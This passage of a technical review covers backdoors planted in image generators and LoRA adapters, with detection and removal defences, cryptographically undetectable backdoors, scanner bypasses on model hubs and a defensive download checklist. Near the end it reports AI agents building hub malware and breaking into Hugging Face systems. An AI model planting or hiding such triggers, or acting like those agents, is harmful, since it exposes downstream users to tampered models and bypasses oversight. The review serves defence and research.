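| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 0.2% is 100 pictures. With 5% poisoned, TooBad came close to full success after three to five passes through the training data, while the older attacks needed 30 to 50 passes and twice as many poisoned examples. Finding the trigger took about five minutes. The attack also worked on a model that generates compressed pictures of celebrity faces, with 98% success at 5% poisoning, compared with 32% for VillanDiffusion. An older type of model, which learns from a different noising scheme, was more resistant, and TooBad had to poison 25% of the training data to reach 69% success.

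TooBad still trains the model with VillanDiffusion's altered noising process, so the attacker must control the training. The experiments therefore don't show that an outsider could plant a picture by slipping 100 files into somebody else's training data. A supplier who controls the training can poison as many examples as they like. For them, the benefits are a shorter training run and less disturbance to ordinary pictures. Truong and Le also report that three existing defences failed to detect the altered models.

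The attacker still has to put the trigger into the noise. *DisDet* (2024) found that early triggers made this noise measurably different from ordinary noise. TooBad's fainter triggers should be harder to spot. But if a company draws all its noise on its own computers, the attacker has no opportunity to add a trigger, however well hidden.

### Triggers that arise by chance

In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) make this objection to most earlier work. They say attacks that depend on choosing the noise on a victim's machine "have little practical value". They designed a backdoor that ordinary random noise sets off at a rate the supplier can influence.

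Aiken and colleagues target a company that uses a diffusion model to make training data for a classifier, such as one that recognises traffic signs. When the company generates pictures of each class, some pictures of one class, called the victim class, contain a small magenta square. The trigger is a pattern only four values wide and four high, so ordinary noise often resembles it closely enough to set off the backdoor. In one test on German traffic signs, triggers of this size produced the square in about 15% of the victim class's pictures, compared with about 1% for triggers twice as wide and high.

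Across three datasets and two samplers, the square appeared in between 3% and 29% of the victim class's pictures. With ordinary noise, it appeared in at most 0.3% of pictures from other classes. FID changed by at most about three points and sometimes improved.

The attack also depended on when the trigger acted during generation. It worked when Aiken and colleagues applied the trigger in the first half or the middle of the denoising steps. It mostly failed when they confined the trigger to the last half, probably because the main features of the picture were already fixed.

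They then trained classifiers on the generated pictures. In one version of the attack, the generator sometimes produced a picture of something else, containing the square, when prompted for the victim class. The resulting classifiers assigned 69% to 99% of test pictures with the square to the victim class, whatever the pictures showed. On pictures without the square, they were at most five percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on clean data.

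A second version is harder to notice, because every picture matches its label and only the square is added. It was less reliable, however, with success rates from 18% to 96%. A third version was supposed to mislead the classifier about only one class, but the square affected other classes too. Aiken and colleagues conclude that their method isn't yet suitable for such precise attacks.

The obvious weakness of an attack that works without the attacker's involvement is that the victim can see it. If 10% of a class's pictures contain a magenta square, someone who looks at 30 of them has a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Aiken and colleagues chose magenta so that a program could count the squares easily. They expect subtler marks to be possible but did not test any in these experiments. The faint patterns that Lu and colleagues spread across whole pictures of airplanes suggest that subtler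 marks are possible.

### Prompts and adapters

A victim can set off a backdoor in a text-to-image model by typing an ordinary phrase. VillanDiffusion showed that a caption can trigger the backdoor even if the attacker changes only the denoising network, not the text encoder. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three other prompt-triggered attacks on Stable Diffusion and measured success rates of 75%, 83% and 98%. All three require the victim to download an altered copy of the whole model.

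Lyu and colleagues put the backdoor in an adapter instead. An adapter is a small file of weight changes, usually made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), that a user adds to a base model to give it a new style or subject. Popular adapters on sharing sites get hundreds of thousands of downloads or more. In one example, the adapter draws a car for "car" but a cat for "cool car". Training an adapter on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples worked only 5.4% of the time, because the model represents the two phrases in nearly the same way while the training examples require different pictures for them. When Lyu and colleagues trained the text encoder to treat the trigger phrase as another name for the target, success rose to 99.8%. On the larger SDXL model, it was 99.6%.

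Stable Diffusion can already draw cats, so this kind of backdoor doesn't need to store a picture. The adapter only changes which words produce cats. Checking that the base model is genuine would not help, because the attacker never modifies it.

Testing each adapter by itself may not help either. *LoRango* (2026) describes two adapters that each work as advertised alone but redirect the model's output when loaded together, without any trigger in the prompt. People often combine adapters, for example one for a character and one for a painting style, so a site hosting 10,000 adapters would have to test about 50 million pairs to rule this out.

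### How diffusion models compare with GANs

The basic GAN method of retraining a finished model with a fidelity term and a stealth term can also be applied to diffusion models, but planting an exact picture in the normal generation process is harder. A GAN turns a code into a picture in one pass, whereas a diffusion model uses a sampler chosen by the user. The supplier doesn't know which sampler that will be, and a backdoor made for one may fail with another. Planting a picture also takes more computation. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff took 32 and 84 GPU hours, respectively, to plant a single 256 × 256 photograph, and neither reproduced it well. Rawat and colleagues planted a larger picture in StyleGAN in less time, though they could use a W+ code that already produced it.

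A diffusion model may be an easier place to hide a picture than a GAN if only someone with the key has to be able to recover it. Chen and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that hides pictures in a small GAN. The GAN method recovered hidden pictures at 47.7 decibels for the small size and 36.4 for the larger, about five and three decibels worse than their method. A diffusion model also takes a step number, which a GAN does not have. This gives the sender an extra place to hide something, because the network accepts combinations of noise and step that ordinary generation never uses.

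Prompts make the biggest practical difference. A service can keep out patterns and chosen codes by drawing all its random numbers itself, but a text-to-image service must still accept users' prompts, and a user may type "cool car" without knowing that it is a trigger.

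## Can the recipient detect or remove a planted picture?

A recipient who has the generator's weights can examine more than its pictures. Rawat and colleagues consider four checks: inspecting the architecture and weights, watching the network's internal activity, sampling many pictures, and searching for a code that produces a suspected picture. They assume the recipient doesn't know the trigger and lacks the means to train a replacement.

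The recipient needs access to the weights. Without it, no practical amount of sampling would reveal an attached second generator that responds only to the trigger.

### Inspecting the weights and internal activity

Some alterations are visible in the file. The ReX attack, which adds units beside the existing ones, leaves large blocks of zeros in the weights because the new units in the middle layers have no connections to the old ones. Rawat and colleagues could recognise ReX in their small generators from these zeros. A trigger with extreme values, such as a code in which every number is 100, may also leave unusually large values in the first layers.

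An unusually large network may have room for a hidden task, but it is hard to say what size is normal because published generators for similar tasks differ in size by a factor of ten. ReD only retrains the existing weights, so it adds no units and leaves no blocks of zeros.

Rawat and colleagues found that the weights of the layer added to the altered StyleGAN looked normal. A recipient who knows the published design could still notice the layer, because the original generator has no weights there. But the supplier could present the new layer as an improvement, and the recipient would then have to find out what else it does.

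The recipient can also run ordinary codes through the network and look for units that almost never respond, since the supplier may have reserved these for the trigger. Rawat and colleagues give no detection rates for this check. It would probably raise many false alarms, because generators evidently have many units that do little for reasons unrelated to a trigger. When Rawat and colleagues switched off the less active half of one layer's units in another experiment, the ordinary digits changed little.

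### Why sampling rarely finds anything

Sampling can find a planted picture only if the picture leaks into ordinary output. Rawat and colleagues prove that some leakage is unavoidable when the generator is continuous, the trigger is among the codes that ordinary sampling can produce, and every planted picture is at least a distance ε from every normal one.

The argument is short. Because the generator G* is continuous, there is a radius δ around the trigger z_t such that

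$$\lVert z - z_t \rVert < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert G^*(z) - G^*(z_t) \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Every code within that radius produces a picture suspiciously close to the planted one. A code drawn from a standard normal distribution has a nonzero chance of landing in any such region, so someone who samples for long enough will eventually see one of these pictures.

Finding a planted picture by trying random codes can take far too long to be practical. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, each code has 128 numbers, and the generator leaks the planted picture whenever all of them are positive. That region is far larger than a supplier would need, but a random code lands in it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. Someone who had drawn a million codes per second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in 10¹⁵ of hitting it.

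A supplier can reduce the leak further by placing the trigger where ordinary codes almost never fall, or by telling users to draw codes from an unusual distribution with a gap around the trigger. Rawat and colleagues therefore treat a complicated sampling distribution, such as a mixture of many normal distributions, as a warning sign, and it is one of the easiest to check for.

To test sampling, they drew a million pictures from each of their small generators and recorded the one closest to the planted devil's face. They also used gradients to search for the closest picture. The table gives squared distances, summed over all the values in a picture.

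| Generator | Digits: closest of a million | Digits: closest found by search | CIFAR-10: closest of a million | CIFAR-10: closest found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 820.6 | 1,078 | 263.2 |
| BAAAN | 1,824 | 0.08 | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 882 | 0.10 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 1,814 | 0.002 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 1,814 | 815.5 | 1,078 | 362.5 |

For ReD and ReX, the closest sample was about as far from the planted devil picture as the closest sample from a clean generator. BAAAN on CIFAR-10 and TrAIL on both datasets produced closer samples, but none resembled the devil.

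This test also gave the defender an advantage, because it measured distances to the known target. Without knowing the target, a recipient could only look for outliers, for example by grouping the samples and examining those furthest from any group. Rawat and colleagues still recommend extensive sampling, which can catch a careless supplier and shows what ordinary users are likely to see.

### Searching for a suspected picture

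The search worked much better than sampling. It followed gradients, as inversion does, from five random starts, and found the planted devil picture in every small GAN altered with BAAAN, TrAIL or ReD. Gradients can guide the search towards the trigger, whereas sampling reaches the region around it only by luck.

A match is meaningful only if a clean generator could not have produced the picture. For digits, the clean generators' error of 820.6 over 784 pixel values averages 1.05 per value. That is impossible on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so the scale is presumably −1 to 1, which is usual for this design. The typical error is then about 51% of the brightness range. A plain mid-grey square would have a total error of at most 784, so the best digit picture was no closer to the devil than that.

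The clean CIFAR-10 generator did better, but its match was still poor. Its error of 263.2 over 3,072 values is a typical error of about 15% of the brightness range, compared with less than 0.1% for the digit generator altered with ReD. With generators this small, a near-perfect match to an unrelated icon is strong evidence of tampering.

The search failed on the GANs altered with ReX, even though one code in each did produce the devil. On CIFAR-10, it did even worse than on the clean generator. Rawat and colleagues tried several triggers and reported the worst result, because they assumed that a supplier would choose the trigger that was hardest to find. The search may have succeeded with some of the others.

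They suspect that the gradients vanish. The added units contribute almost nothing for ordinary codes, so small changes to such a code don't guide the search toward the different picture these units could produce. A search that instead tried to maximize the added units' activity worked better. It requires knowing which units the supplier added, but the blocks of zeros in the weights may reveal them. In a smaller network, a variational autoencoder altered with ReX, the ordinary search found the devil with an error of only 0.02.

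Combining the checks is therefore more useful than relying on one. The search detects ReD, which leaves the architecture unchanged, and the zeros reveal ReX in the small GANs, where the search fails.

### Searching a large generator

The search is harder to interpret for StyleGAN because the clean generator can already reproduce so many pictures. If a recipient searches W+ and finds a stop sign, this doesn't suggest tampering, since the clean generator can produce one too.

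A recipient should instead search Z, the 512 numbers that users normally supply, and run the same search on a trusted copy of the generator. If the suspect copy produces a clear stop sign and the trusted one produces only distorted faces, someone has probably altered the suspect copy so that a normal input produces the sign.

Z searches are inaccurate even for faces, so a failed search is weak evidence that no picture was planted. Rawat and colleagues conclude that such a search seems to be the only way to detect their altered StyleGAN, but they don't report trying one.

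Searching W might work better for this particular attack. The added layer receives a single vector w, so some w must produce the stop sign, whereas W searches on the released StyleGAN gave poor results for pictures other than faces. The recipient would still need a trusted copy for comparison, and the search might not detect a different attack.

The recipient also has to guess what the supplier planted. A classifier has a limited number of possible answers, so a defender can look for a trigger for each one, but a generator has no such list of possible outputs. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls search-based detection "nearly infeasible" for diffusion models for this reason, and GANs have the same problem.

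A company could list the pictures that would embarrass it most and search the generator for each one. The 2019 W+ search took seven minutes per picture, so searching for 10,000 pictures would take one graphics processor about seven weeks, longer than training StyleGAN from scratch on one processor. Faster hardware would shorten the search, but it would still miss any picture that nobody thought to list.

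### Removing a picture without finding it

A recipient may be able to remove a planted picture without knowing the trigger or the target. One method is distillation, which trains a new generator to imitate the suspect one on ordinary codes only. The new generator has little chance to learn a picture that almost never appears for these codes, so hiding the picture better makes it less likely to survive distillation.

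Rawat and colleagues tried distillation on their altered digit generators. The table shows the squared distance between the planted devil picture and the trigger's output before and after. The last column gives the typical change in ordinary digits, converted from their squared distances using a brightness scale from −1 to 1.

| Original attack | Distance before | Distance after | Typical change in ordinary digits |
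|---|---|---|---|
| BAAAN | 0.14 | 1,418 | 7% |
| TrAIL | 0.16 | 980 | 6% |
| ReD | 0.008 | 2,304 | 7% |
| ReX | 0.41 | 2,314 | 9% |

The devil no longer appeared in any of the four cases. For ReD and ReX, the trigger's output was now as far from the devil as an ordinary digit might be. For BAAAN and TrAIL, the output was still closer to the devil than any of a million digits from the clean generator, so a faint trace may have remained.

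The computation required is a bigger problem for large generators, because distillation adjusts every weight of the new network. Rawat and colleagues doubt that it would be practical for StyleGAN, and they question whether squared pixel distance is a good enough measure for training such a generator. A recipient with enough computing power and expertise to do this might not have needed to download a generator.

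Continuing to train the suspect generator should take less computation than distilling it into a new network. The recipient trains a copy of the generator to reproduce the original's ordinary pictures, hoping that the copy will forget anything the training doesn't reinforce. But if the copy already reproduces those pictures perfectly, the training should barely change the weights, including those that produce the planted picture. Distillation is more reliable in principle because the new network doesn't start with those weights.

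The recipient can also try pruning, which removes units that seem unnecessary. Rawat and colleagues measured how strongly each output of the first layer responded to 10,000 ordinary codes, then switched off the weakest ones. With half of the outputs off, the trigger no longer produced a proper devil in the generators altered with TrAIL, ReD or ReX, and ordinary digits changed little. In the ReX generator, the trigger produced a digit again. In the BAAAN generator, however, the trigger still produced an almost unchanged devil.

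None of these repairs would remove a fault that appears in ordinary output. If a supplier has trained a generator to add a faint pattern to every picture of an airplane, a distilled copy will learn to add it too.

### Defences for diffusion models

Aiken and colleagues divide defences for diffusion models into those that check the starting noise, those that try to recover the trigger, and those that look for unusual outputs. Most of these defences work only if the attack has a particular form.

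Noise checks such as *DisDet* can flag a trigger when someone uses it, but they cannot show whether a model contains a planted picture before then. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises one detector for requiring a candidate trigger, because finding the trigger is often much harder than verifying it.

Elijah, a 2024 defence, tries to recover the trigger from the model. It searches for a pattern that shifts the denoising process towards a fixed target, checks whether the resulting pictures are suspiciously similar, and then retrains the model to ignore the pattern. Aiken and colleagues tested the recovery step on their own attack, which makes the model add a magenta square to pictures of one class. They counted a recovery as successful if the recovered pattern produced the square more often than ordinary noise did.

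At Elijah's original setting, this succeeded in none of 15 attempts on CIFAR-10 and in all 15 on German traffic signs. Changing one setting raised the CIFAR-10 result to 6 out of 15. But many of the patterns recovered on traffic signs had only a modest effect. At the original setting, they raised the share of pictures with the square by about 21 percentage points.

These tests also searched the class known to be affected. A real defender would have to try all 43 classes of German signs. With five attempts per class and 512 pictures per attempt, as in the experiment, someone would have to inspect about 110,000 pictures.

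Other defences assume that a trigger always leads to the same picture, so they look for outputs that are too similar. Aiken and colleagues did not test these defences because their attack produces many different pictures, each with a small square.

Text-to-image models need different methods because the trigger may be any word or phrase. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) reports that TERD and Diff-Cleanse, two defences designed for noise triggers, are of limited use against text triggers.

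Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look for disturbances in the denoising process. At each step, they compare the noise that the network predicts with its prediction at the neighbouring step:

$$\text{TNC}_t(c) = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\, \hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

Here c is the prompt, MSE is the average squared difference, and TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. Neighbouring predictions are similar for an ordinary prompt, but a triggered prompt makes the network steer the picture towards the attacker's target, which causes a jump at some steps. The method estimates the normal mean and standard deviation of TNC at each step from 500 clean samples. It flags a prompt if TNC at any monitored step exceeds that step's mean by more than a set threshold, which is between 2.5 and 6 standard deviations depending on how variable the step normally is.

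The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. NaviT2I, an earlier method that examines neuron activity, was the best of the competing detectors on average. "Attack success" is how often a triggered prompt produced the attacker's result. BadT2I trains the model on poisoned examples, EvilEdit edits a few weights, and the personalised attack teaches the model a false meaning from a few pictures.

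| Attack | Accuracy, NaviT2I | Accuracy, Backdoor Sentinel | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 91% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 75% | 91% | 100% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 63% | 74% | 47% | 4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 94% | 96% | – | – |
| Personalised attack | 53% | 75% | 93% | 2% |

The repair starts from one flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions of it that keep the original words, so each version still contains the unknown trigger. A second image model, which must behave normally on this prompt, draws the pictures that the prompt should have produced. The suspect model then learns to follow the normal denoising process for those pictures, but only at the steps where the disturbance appeared. This took about three minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

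Repair barely changed the average FID of ordinary pictures, from 42.9 to 42.4. FID improved greatly for the personalised attack but worsened by between four and eight points for the other three attacks in the repair test.

Detection was less accurate on newer models. On SDXL, accuracy averaged 79% over four attacks. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, it averaged 81%, but Wang and colleagues tested only the two versions of BadT2I and had to replace the noise comparison with a similar measure. NaviT2I scored only 51% on that model, about the same as guessing.

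They also tried to evade their own detector. An attacker can train the backdoored model to keep neighbouring predictions similar, which makes detection less accurate but also visibly worsens the pictures. Even without such evasion, the detector works poorly if the clean samples and the suspect prompt use different guidance settings, which control how strictly the model follows a prompt. The operator therefore needs a separate baseline for each setting.

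Even a detector with 94% accuracy may be difficult to use, because triggers are rare. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a typical test, with 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 triggered ones for each attack. In a real service, perhaps one prompt in a million contains a trigger. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts, a service with a million prompts a day would get about 50,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

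*Backdoor Sentinel* also works only once somebody enters the trigger, so it can't clear a newly downloaded model. *TokenScanner* (2026), by contrast, checks adapters for text-to-image models before anyone uses them. It scans the text encoder's whole vocabulary for suspicious tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which the model divides a prompt. The scan doesn't require knowing the trigger or the target, or generating any pictures. Scanning single tokens is manageable, since Stable Diffusion's original encoder has about 49,000 of them. But there are more than two billion ordered pairs, so a trigger that combines harmless words could be much harder to find.

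A picture hidden behind a secret seed and step number would escape all these methods, because it never appears in normal generation.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

A better detector might find what the current ones miss, but cryptography limits what detectors can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a supplier can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient test will find it. In their example, the supplier of a bank's loan-approval classifier can tell a customer how to change a few digits of an application so that the bank will approve it.

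Their first construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can verify. The altered classifier checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for another part. If so, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ would require forging a signature.

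This protects the backdoor only from someone who can query the model but not inspect it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the signature check is easy to discover in the weights.

The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights and training data, but it works only for particular simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The supplier trains the network in the normal way and tampers only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling the tampered numbers from genuinely random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

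*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this proof doesn't directly apply to ordinary pre-trained networks, because it compares the altered weights with a known random distribution and nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers more kinds of network by using obfuscation, which turns a program into an unreadable version that does the same thing. The kind it requires is still far too inefficient for practical use.

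*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for some deep networks. The supplier knows a secret vector that barely changes the output when added to any input. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the altered and unaltered models differ statistically by only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. When m is much smaller than n, an inspector could hardly tell them apart even with unlimited computing power.

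However, the result doesn't apply to generators like StyleGAN. It requires whole-number inputs and a first layer that shrinks them using fixed random weights, whereas StyleGAN takes continuous codes and trains its first layer. The backdoor also makes different inputs give nearly the same output, but planting a picture requires making one input give a very unusual output.

There are proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who inspects a model's weights, but no one appears to have extended them to image generators. The signature construction, however, should carry over easily. A supplier could build a generator that treats the last digits of a code's numbers as a signature and draws the planted picture if the signature is valid. This generator would not be continuous, so the proof that planted pictures must leak would not apply. A customer who could only request pictures would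 have no realistic chance of noticing the planted one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this protection is impossible if the attacker works only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The training procedure must then be able to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. This is little help to someone who has downloaded a generator, because they usually have no examples of triggers and a supplier can edit the weights directly.

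Goldwasser and colleagues also show that signature-based backdoors can survive further training, so retraining a suspect model may not remove them. Distilling the model into a new network should work better. If nobody without the key can find an input that reveals the backdoor, the ordinary codes used for distillation won't reveal it either, so the new network will learn only what it would have learned from a clean generator.

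## What else can a downstream user rely on?

Inspecting a generator cannot rule out a planted picture, so a company also has to consider who made the file, whether anyone changed it in transit, and what it does when someone loads it.

### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a hash of a file, computed with a function such as SHA-256. If the recipient's checksum matches the maker's, the two files are almost certainly identical. But a checksum on the download page mostly protects against damaged downloads, because an attacker who can replace the file there can usually replace the checksum too.

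A digital signature is harder to replace because making one requires the maker's secret key. The industry group OpenSSF (2025) has published a specification for signing models, with contributors from companies including Google, NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft. The signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes, so changing a weight or swapping a configuration file invalidates it. NVIDIA signs models this way just before publishing them in its online catalogue. StyleGAN came out in 2019, years before this system existed.

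The recipient has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a free tool that checks a signature against an identity the user supplies and the login service that confirms that identity. Without this check, a signature that an impostor made under their own name would count as valid.

A valid signature proves that a particular person or organisation signed exactly these files, but not that the signer was honest. A supplier could sign a StyleGAN with a planted stop sign as easily as a clean one. Google (2025) argues that signing a model during training and checking it at every later step guarantees that users can trust it, provided that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. That guarantee also requires an honest developer, which the recipient of an unknown generator cannot assume.

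Signatures also stop working when someone converts or compresses the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each such change requires a new signature. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied compressed language models, which usually come from someone other than the original developer. That person can produce a valid signature for a backdoored copy as well as for a faithful one.

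The best check would be to repeat the compression and compare the results. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to do this. They tried it with four of the repositories and could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested from the published information alone. After adding two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Even an exact match would only clear whoever compressed the model of tampering, since faithful compression of a backdoored original also gives a match.

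### Training records and in-house training

A user could learn more about a model's contents from a record of how its maker trained it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, sets out a plan for tamper-proof records about models. Sharif has drafted an internet standard that covers signatures for training data, weights and individual outputs.

Signing a record prevents others from changing it later, but the maker could have lied when writing it. Ordinary software allows a stronger check, because users can rebuild it and compare the results. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical to the last byte when rebuilt. This check is harder for a GAN, because retraining it takes as much computation as the original training, and small differences in hardware or software usually lead to different weights. A training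 record is therefore mostly useful for holding the maker responsible if the record turns out to be false.

A company can avoid depending on a supplier's weights by training its own generator, which may be more affordable than the early papers on backdoors assumed. Chu and colleagues estimated $2,400 for StyleGAN3, which is probably less than a careful security review would cost. The company would still need suitable photographs and someone who can get a GAN to train properly. It would also have to trust the photographs, since Neeko hides a second task in the training data.

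Fine-tuning a downloaded generator on the company's own pictures is cheaper but gives much less assurance. It starts from the supplier's weights, and nothing in the new pictures trains the network to stop responding to a trigger.

### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

An attacker can use a model file to take over a computer before the model has produced anything. Many models, including NVIDIA's release of StyleGAN, come as pickle files, a standard format for saving Python objects. Python carries out the instructions in a pickle while loading it, and those instructions can start any program.

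SafeTensors avoids this by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them. Düzgün explains that its loader also rejects a file that contains anything beyond the arrays the file lists, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

Other formats that sound safe may not be. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines tools that advertise their security and can restore a whole model from one file. It reports six previously unknown flaws that each let an attacker run code, including some in the "safe mode" setting of the software library Keras. A file that holds only weights gives an attacker fewer opportunities, because the user supplies the network's code separately.

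Model-sharing sites, or hubs, also scan uploads. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face checks every file for known malware, lists suspicious components in pickle files, and uses two outside scanning services. Kaggle, Google's hub, does not publicly document any such scans. According to The Next Web (2026), one of Hugging Face's partners, Protect AI, has scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%, though many issues counted as suspicious are not attacks.

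None of this would find a planted picture, because the weights that produce it are ordinary numbers with nothing in them for a malware scanner to flag.

### What attackers have uploaded

Most of the incidents that security researchers documented on public hubs in 2025 and 2026 involved harmful code. In the nullifAI incident of early 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. The hub's scanner missed them, probably because they used an unusual compression format.

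ReversingLabs also found that the scanner failed on damaged pickle files. The scanner checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python runs the instructions in order until it reaches the damage. An attacker could therefore put the harmful code first and the damage after it. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and updated the scanner.

Flagging a file doesn't necessarily stop people from downloading it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files named as LoRA adapters that, when loaded, ran commands that searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the repository as unsafe, but it was still publicly available when Ali reported it.

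Attackers have also put harmful code outside the weights file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that came with instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the numbers.

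A similar case in November 2026 shows why scanning the weights is not enough. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports on an investigation by the security company JFrog. An AI agent had uploaded a fake language model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. Anyone who allowed the model's code to run would have started the attack before loading any weights. A second upload contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. JFrog found no sign of real victims.

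Attackers can also change a repository after people have started to trust it. In the largest campaign Düzgün found, the attacker first uploaded language models with a dormant program attached. They later rewrote the message template so that the models would prompt users to run a command that started the program. A company that checked the first version and then updated automatically would have received the altered template.

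The hub can also be attacked. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that anyone altered public models. If an intruder replaced a model, a checksum on the same site might not reveal the change, but a signature made with a key kept elsewhere would.

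None of these reports describes a planted image, but the researchers were looking for harmful code.

### Official guidance and legal duties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers these risks in its voluntary 2025 guide to adversarial machine learning. NIST recommends scanning model files and using formats such as SafeTensors. For backdoors that inspection cannot find, it relies instead on controlling who has access to a model and vetting outside components.

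A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend on what it builds. The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, but these should not apply to StyleGAN. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, while StyleGAN needed fewer than 10²¹ and has only one narrow use. A company that retrains a general-purpose model becomes responsible as a provider if the retraining uses more than about a third of the original computation.

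The stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many that identify people from their faces at a distance. Providers of these systems must take appropriate measures against tampering with training data and pre-trained components. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, so companies need to check the current dates.

The Act also requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a component promises the information and help that the provider of a high-risk system needs. But suppliers who release a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that uses an open-source face generator in a high-risk system may therefore have to guard against tampering without any right to the supplier's help.

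### An example: 100,000 faces for training data

Suppose that a company wants 100,000 artificial faces to train a face detector, and plans to download a generator built like StyleGAN. It could take these steps, in this order:

1. **Find a known source.** The company should follow a link from the developer's own website instead of searching a hub, and ignore download counts. This protects against impostors like the fake OpenAI repository. It is also the main protection against faults that the later steps can't detect.

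2. **Verify the file.** It should check the signature, or compare the checksum with one from a separate source, and keep using that exact version. This catches changes made after release. If the file is a pickle, someone should open it only on an isolated computer, then save the weights as SafeTensors. Any hidden program would then have nothing to steal and no way to contact its owner.

3. **Compare it with the reference architecture.** The simplest way is to load the weights into the developer's published code. An attached second generator would not fit, and neither would the extra layer that Rawat and colleagues added to StyleGAN. If the supplier insists on different code, the company should find out why. Rawat and colleagues warn that random or rounding operations inside a network may be there to block gradient searches for planted pictures. Retrained weights would pass this step, so a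 suspicious company should also search for the pictures it fears most.

4. **Use its own random seeds.** The company should delete any seed in the sample code and get a new one from the operating system's random number generator. A supplier who chose a trigger by running the sample program in advance would then have no better chance than luck.

5. **Draw codes from Z only.** The company's program should draw the 512 numbers and the noise inputs itself, and accept neither from anyone else. This stops an employee or another program from using a W+ code to produce a picture of their choice, or from entering a trigger they know.

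6. **Screen the outputs.** A face detector can discard pictures without a face, and a person should look at a random sample. If 300 pictures show no fault, the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of them. This would catch a coloured square that appears in a tenth of the pictures, but probably not a faint pattern like the one that Lu and colleagues added to airplanes.

7. **Keep logs.** The company should record the file's hash, the software versions, the seeds and the codes. The codes for 100,000 faces take up only about 205 megabytes. If someone later reveals a trigger, the company can search the log and find out whether it ever used that code. Without a log, it would have trouble showing that the faces were clean.
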